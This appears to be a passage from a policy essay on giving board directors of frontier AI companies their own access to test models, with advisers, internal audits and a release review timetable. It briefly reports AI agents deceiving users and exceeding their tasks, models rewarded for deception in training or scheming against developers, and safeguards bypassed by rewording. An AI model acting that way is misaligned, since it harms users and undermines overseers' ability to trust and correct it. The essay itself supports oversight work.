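Lawyers worry, as Bafus and colleagues did in their advice to boards, that directors with their own sources of information will start to second-guess management. This could easily happen with a model. A director who dislikes its tone might ask an engineer to change it, and the engineer might feel unable to refuse. The director might also become attached to a model she had helped improve, and judge it less strictly when deciding whether to approve it.

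These are reasons to limit what she does with her findings. She can describe what she saw, ask management to explain it and tell the rest of the board, but she should leave the repair to the staff. After the door plug blew out, members of Boeing's safety committee joined a factory inspection without becoming managers of the factory. The board also remains responsible for oversight when a company uses outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement a company's governance but cannot replace it.

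Giving directors access also increases the risk of a leak. Directors have other jobs, often in the same industry, and their laptops might be easier to attack than the company's network. But outside red teamers and OpenAI's own employees already use its models before release, so eleven directors would add little risk. The risk of a leak is a stronger objection to sharing helpful-only models, which lack refusal training, but directors rarely need these because they can't judge most of the dangerous answers.

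Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need privacy, for example to keep their test questions from the developer. A director's prompts pass through the company's own systems. If staff read them, they could adjust the model to do well on those questions, and she would learn little from her next test. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data.

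The objection about time is harder to answer. A director who has ten hours for a new model could instead spend them on the safety team's disagreements, the list of recent incidents and a talk with an outside assessor. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an hour with an incident list would have been more useful than a week with the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, found that even specialist outside evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR lacked the time and access they needed to test rigorously.

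However, a director learns much more in the first hours of testing than in later ones. Ten varied runs give her a better-than-even chance of seeing a failure that occurs 8% of the time, but she would need hundreds to have the same chance of seeing one that occurs at Astra's rate. An afternoon with each major new model is probably about right, with the rest of her time spent on documents and people. Testing will also help her understand the documents, because she will have some idea of what the numbers in them look like in use.

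### What to test and what to leave to others

A director can judge a model's general capability well by trying it on her own work. If she spent twenty years in insurance, she can tell a good analysis of a claim from a fluent bad one, and she may notice things the company's engineers would miss. If she tries enough different tasks, she will also find frequent failures in an afternoon, such as invented references or safeguards that fail when she makes simple changes to the wording of a request.

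Testing is especially useful for checking whether a briefing matches the product. If management reports that the model refuses requests for help with fraud, a director can make twenty such requests in different words. If the model helps with even a few, that would contradict the briefing. She needs to test the same version and settings that the briefing describes, because otherwise her results could differ from an accurate briefing.

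A director can't settle questions about rare failures by testing a model herself. Companies have better methods for estimating how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In one, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, staff have the new model write its own replies to conversations from real use, then count the problems. Models don't seem able to tell these replays from real traffic, so evaluation awareness is less of a problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports useful estimates for four releases in the GPT-5 series, including predictions for GPT-5.4 that the researchers made without seeing the outcome. But replaying an agent's use of software tools realistically is still difficult.

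OpenAI still prefers purpose-built tests for dangers that are rare but severe, because real conversations seldom contain them. But *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) notes that hand-written tests can be narrow or easy for a model to recognise. A board therefore needs results from both purpose-built tests and real conversations, along with records of past incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and 25 of them involved both exceeding the task and some form of deception. A director can learn more about such behaviour by reading a dozen of those cases than by waiting for it to occur while she is using a model.

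Testing a model for dangerous expertise requires specialists, because most directors can't tell whether its answers are correct. A virologist can judge whether a protocol would work, and staff at a government laboratory may know things about weapons that the developer is not allowed to know. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas. A director can still ask who the specialists were, how long they had and which version of the model they tested.

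Testing a model tells a director least about how it behaved during training. A finished model may behave well in conversation even though its training rewarded deception for a time, and she can't retrieve the training records by prompting it. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider could, but argues that an independent team can read the sensitive records and publish only its conclusion. It also argues that a team will get better at spotting models that scheme against their developers by studying several companies. Apollo sells this kind of expertise, but a director who wants to know what happened in training has no better option than to have someone independent read the records.

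## How to give a board access

A director needs a login to test a model for an afternoon, and help from other people to run the same test several hundred times or read the incident logs. A board can provide both by giving its members accounts, hiring its own advisers, and having an internal audit team report to it.

### Accounts for directors

No frontier developer appears to have published rules for directors' accounts. The closest guide is a proposal for auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how people can examine sensitive material without being able to take it away.

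A director's account should include the version employees are using, the release candidate once there is one, and the last released model for comparison. The models should run with the same settings and tools that the company's testers use. Helpful-only versions, which lack refusal training, are better left to advisers, though a director could try one with an adviser in the room.

A board member's account should open when internal deployment begins, since ordinary staff can use the model by then. Before that, she could try checkpoints by appointment.

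For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues recommend a clean room, an isolated workspace from which nobody can copy anything. The auditor uses a virtual desktop, a computer that runs on the company's servers and sends only a picture to the auditor's screen. The desktop connects only to approved models, and the company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture. For a few secrets, the auditor has to come to the company's headquarters.

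These rules would be awkward for a director. She couldn't paste in an insurance claim she wanted the model to analyse, or save an answer that worried her, so the system would need to provide an upload folder and keep transcripts. She would also have few sessions if each one required a flight to San Francisco. A sensible compromise is to give her a company laptop at home for the release candidate and a room at the office for early checkpoints and helpful-only versions.

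The company should log everything she does, partly to catch leaks, but keep her prompts from the staff who train the model. It could split the logs so that its security team sees when she logged in, how much she used the model and any automatic alerts, while someone who works for the board keeps the text. If an alert suggested a leak, security staff could open the transcript after telling the committee's chair. Developers would see only what she chose to send them.

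The logs would also show how many directors used their accounts. A board could publish that number every year without revealing anything about the company's models.

Accounts cost little money, but they take some engineering time with each new model and slightly increase the risk of a leak.

### Advisers who work for the board

Even two advisers would make a large difference to a part-time committee. One might be an engineer skilled at elicitation, and the other an investigator who can read incident logs and interview staff. They would need the same security clearance as the company's researchers and a budget for hiring specialists such as virologists.

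Management shouldn't control that budget from year to year. Schuett and colleagues warned that a company can use its funding of an oversight panel as leverage. They described how Meta pays for its Oversight Board, an outside panel that rules on which posts Facebook and Instagram may remove. Meta funded the panel's budget of $20 million a year through a trust, several years in advance.

Caputo suggested similar protection for the internal safety teams whose work boards rely on. The board would approve appointments to these teams, the company would set aside funding for them regardless of its growth, and their members would be protected from dismissal. He took the idea from independent agencies such as the US Federal Reserve, and accepted that these protections would slow some decisions.

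Management can reasonably screen advisers for security. But if it can reject candidates without giving a reason, it is in effect choosing the advisers. The committee should hear management's objections and then decide.

Advisers cost much more than accounts, and some of their work may repeat checks the company has already done. Schuett and colleagues also noted that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an oversight panel to do it. Directors could come to depend on two advisers as heavily as they once depended on management, which is a good reason for them to keep trying the models themselves.

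### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind has already given overseers their own money for tests. In February 2016, two years after Google bought it, the company set up DeepMind Health and appointed nine unpaid Independent Reviewers to scrutinise the division. Its main product, Streams, was an app that alerted hospital staff to possible acute kidney injury. Streams did not use AI at the time, so it was much easier to test than a frontier model.

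The reviewers signed no confidentiality agreement and could hire anyone without DeepMind's approval. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to the increase, according to their first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

The reviewers did not have the expertise to judge the security of Streams themselves, so they invited three firms to bid and hired First Base Technologies. Its analysts spent two weeks examining the app, the servers, the data centre and how DeepMind wrote software. They found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the reviewers published the results in full. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, his account of chairing the panel, Julian Huppert recalls that when he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider doing the same, it said it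 didn't need to because it knew its software was secure.

The reviewers also paid for a legal opinion on DeepMind's use of records from 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, concluded that DeepMind had handled the data only on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital was responsible for any breach of data protection law. The UK's data protection regulator took the same view of DeepMind's role and found that the hospital had broken the law.

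Some of the commissioned work was more practical. Ergonomics specialists found that staff couldn't operate the app in surgical gloves. They also recommended a warning for when a device lost its signal, and DeepMind later developed one.

The campaign group medConfidential likened the reviewers' report to an alibi from DeepMind's mum. It objected that DeepMind had used none of the existing ways to test such software without confidential patient data.

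The panel was less rigorous in following up the security test than in setting it up. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) printed the company's reply, in which DeepMind said that several fixes were planned and one was held up by third-party software. The panel then wrote that DeepMind had dealt with the issues and that it saw no need for another audit that year. The company may have finished the work in the meantime, but the panel mentioned no outside check. Overseers who pay for a test should set aside enough money to repeat it.

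The panel also became a little less independent. The reviewers proposed an annual payment of £6,157 each and agreed to give the company five working days' notice before publishing anything outside their annual report. DeepMind kept the final say over new appointments.

In the same June 2018 report, the reviewers asked whether DeepMind Health could keep its promises if Google's parent company, Alphabet, told it to break them. Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been set up for a UK entity and was unlikely to suit a global effort. According to Huppert, neither of the groups that took over DeepMind Health's work used an equivalent approach.

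The reviewers could commission tests and publish the results, but they had no power over the company, and a reorganisation was enough to end their work. A board's advisers would be harder to remove if the company's charter guaranteed their role. Huppert also found that, without a confidentiality agreement, the reviewers couldn't be told about some matters at Alphabet. A board's advisers would have to sign one, so they would see more than the reviewers did but could tell the public less.

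### An internal audit function

An internal audit function is a permanent team that checks whether a company's controls work. It is part of the company but reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. Typically, the staff who build a product are responsible for its risks, specialists in areas such as security and compliance advise and challenge them, and the auditors check both groups.

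Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, found no public sign that these developers had internal auditors. He argued that auditors could sit in when staff discuss evaluation results, check whether the company follows its own safety framework, and give employees someone outside management to approach about misconduct. He expected audits to cause delays, and thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's checks on GPT-4 that took further weeks or months to fix. He thought such a delay would have been good for society and perhaps for OpenAI.

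In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues identified four practical choices: what to audit, who does it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or how people make decisions about it. Gomez and colleagues rated audits of the model as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheap and stay useful for longer, but they can miss technical failures. For example, in 2017 the credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security incidents, but attackers exploited known software flaws that it hadn't fixed.

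These ratings are judgements, but even a cheap audit of decision-making could have caught Microsoft's Indian test of GPT-4.

Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year. That is slow for frontier AI, where a major model came out about every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. They suggest keeping annual audits for decision-making and adding rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after a safety incident or another surprise. Software could also check some controls continuously, but someone would have to audit the software.

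One sample plan allows 100 days for auditing cybersecurity evaluations and 80 for auditing incident response. If these are person-days, five people could finish the longer audit in four working weeks.

#### Access, security and independence

The company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees work inside the company's security systems and know how it operates, but outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may want to sell the company consulting services. The firm also needs sensitive data, which the company may refuse to let off its premises.

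Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an in-house head of audit runs the programme and brings in outside specialists. The head can keep the most secret material from the specialists and give them checked answers instead. This protects the material but weakens the specialists' independence, because they rely on an employee's account of evidence they haven't seen.

The security objection to outside auditors is weaker than it was in 2025. Outside assessors embedded at OpenAI now study unreleased models on the company's premises and devices, so they can see sensitive data without taking it out of the company.

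#### Four kinds of information

Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors need into four kinds, following an earlier classification by Homewood and colleagues.

| Kind | Examples | What it helps an auditor judge | Security risk | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is supposed to decide | Low | Ordinary company login |
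| Procedural | Written procedures, system documents, evaluation methods | Whether the controls are well designed | Moderate | Ordinary login with a confidentiality agreement |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high | Supervised review |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, evaluation results | Whether the model and systems behave as reported | Highest | Clean room, with limits on time and use |

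The differences matter because a company can look well run in its documents. An auditor with procedural information could have confirmed that OpenAI's software for checking models' reasoning was well designed, but would have needed operational or technical information to discover that the software wasn't running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Auditors also have to state whether their evidence supports "reasonable assurance" or only "limited assurance", which requires less evidence. A director who reads "limited assurance" should ask what the auditors couldn't see.

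An audit team has problems that money alone won't solve. Schuett found few people who understood both auditing and frontier AI, and warned that executives often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. At OpenAI, the team would also need to report directly to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If it reported only to the public benefit corporation's audit committee, the SSC would get the team's findings second-hand.

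### A release, from eight weeks before launch

Suppose a developer is about to launch a frontier model. The developer's safety committee has four part-time directors and employs two advisers. The timetable below is illustrative, and its hours are rough estimates.

| Weeks before launch | Step | Hours for each director | Hours for both advisers together | Hours for company staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
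| 8 | Notice to the committee | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | Accounts open, with a lesson for each director | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | Directors and advisers test the model | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 5 and 4 | Advisers investigate and report | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | Written questions to management | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| 2 | Repeat tests on the release candidate | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| 1 | Meeting and decision | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Launch day | Check that the right version goes out | 0 | 2 | 2 |
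| Total | | 13 | 154 | 86 |

**Eight weeks before launch**, management gives the committee the planned date, the model's expected risk tier, a list of open incidents, and a list of every product that will use the model, including partners' products. No developer is known to give its directors this much notice of a release. Meta's Oversight Board is a loose precedent, since Schuett and colleagues report that its members get at least eight weeks' written notice of in-person meetings.

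**Seven weeks before**, the directors get accounts on the current version, which is trained to refuse some requests, and an adviser gives them an hour's lesson. The advisers also get a helpful-only version, which lacks that training, on an isolated machine. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, so only the directors' accounts would be new.

**Six weeks before**, each director spends an afternoon trying the model on problems from her own work. The advisers run the board's private test set of 60 tasks ten times on each version. These 600 runs per version give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in 200.

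Comparing the two versions helps the committee decide what to ask next. If the helpful-only version completes a dangerous task and the other refuses, the public's protection depends on the safeguards, and the committee should ask how hard anyone has tried to break them. If neither completes the task, the safeguards matter less, though the advisers may have failed to draw out the ability.

The advisers reuse most of the tasks on each new model so that the committee can see what has changed. They replace some each time in case the company has learned what they are. Schuett describes a similar practice, in which a separate team tests a model with prompts the developers haven't seen, but here the test set belongs to the board.

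In the next two weeks, the advisers read the company's evaluations and incident records, talk to staff and write a short report. The report lists anything they asked for but didn't get. METR has done similar work at Anthropic.

**Three weeks before**, the committee sends management at most ten written questions. It might ask who tested the model for biological risks, for how long and on which version. Management must answer within a week and attach the evidence. Anthropic gave METR written answers of this kind for a 2025 review, according to Gomez and colleagues. Under such a rule, Toner would not have had to ask for the approvals of GPT-4's features.

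**Two weeks before launch**, the company finishes the release candidate. The directors repeat their saved prompts and the advisers repeat the private tests, because late changes can weaken safeguards. The advisers also record the model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its files that changes if the files change. On launch day, they check that the released version has the same code. Gomez and colleagues list this comparison among the checks an auditor could make.

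In the final week, the committee meets for two hours. It can approve the release, attach conditions or delay it. The minutes record the decision, any disagreement and which model versions each director used. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release, and boards ordinarily keep minutes.

The review takes 292 hours, including 52 from the four directors. Each adviser works about ten hours a week. That is a modest effort for a frontier model, but a committee would struggle to repeat it for every release. Reviews of OpenAI's three launches in the autumn of 2026 would have overlapped and taken each director 39 hours. A committee could reserve the full timetable for models that are significantly more capable or reach a higher risk tier, and review the others in a week.

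A board that receives information on a timetable tied to launches can also miss dangers during development. The SSC would have received notice of GPT-6 Astra around July 9, and it would have seen the list of open incidents before the attack on Hugging Face only by chance. The committee should therefore get that list every week, whether or not a launch is coming.

### What makes access fail

A director who needs permission each time may never ask for it, like the director who spoke to Nathan Labenz. By asking, she also reveals her concerns to management. Directors should automatically get an account for each new model, and management should have to give the committee a written reason for closing one.

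Late access can be almost as bad as none. Schuett and colleagues warned that a company can delay information or hide the important parts in long documents. If a director gets her login two days before launch, she may find a serious problem when customers and the press already expect the model. The committee could adopt a rule that postpones its decision by one day for each day access is late.

The company might also supply a weaker version, such as an older checkpoint or one with fewer tools or a lower limit on reasoning. This can happen by mistake, as OpenAI's staff first suspected in Labenz's case. A fingerprint would show which model the advisers have, but not whether its settings are right. The advisers can check the settings by repeating a few of the company's evaluations. If the company reports a score of 70% and the advisers get 40%, they need to find out why before they trust their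 other results.

The most damaging failure is when staff or testers suffer for talking to directors. Labenz lost his place on the red team and Mikita Balesni lost his job, so other staff may wonder whether it is safe to talk to directors. No public evidence shows that OpenAI dismissed Balesni for doing so.

A company can state in writing that talking to a director never breaches confidentiality and that staff don't have to report such conversations. Only the committee should be able to dismiss its advisers or the head of internal audit. Even then, an engineer who wants a promotion may hesitate to be seen with a director. If directors routinely meet staff from every safety team without managers present, no single conversation will stand out.
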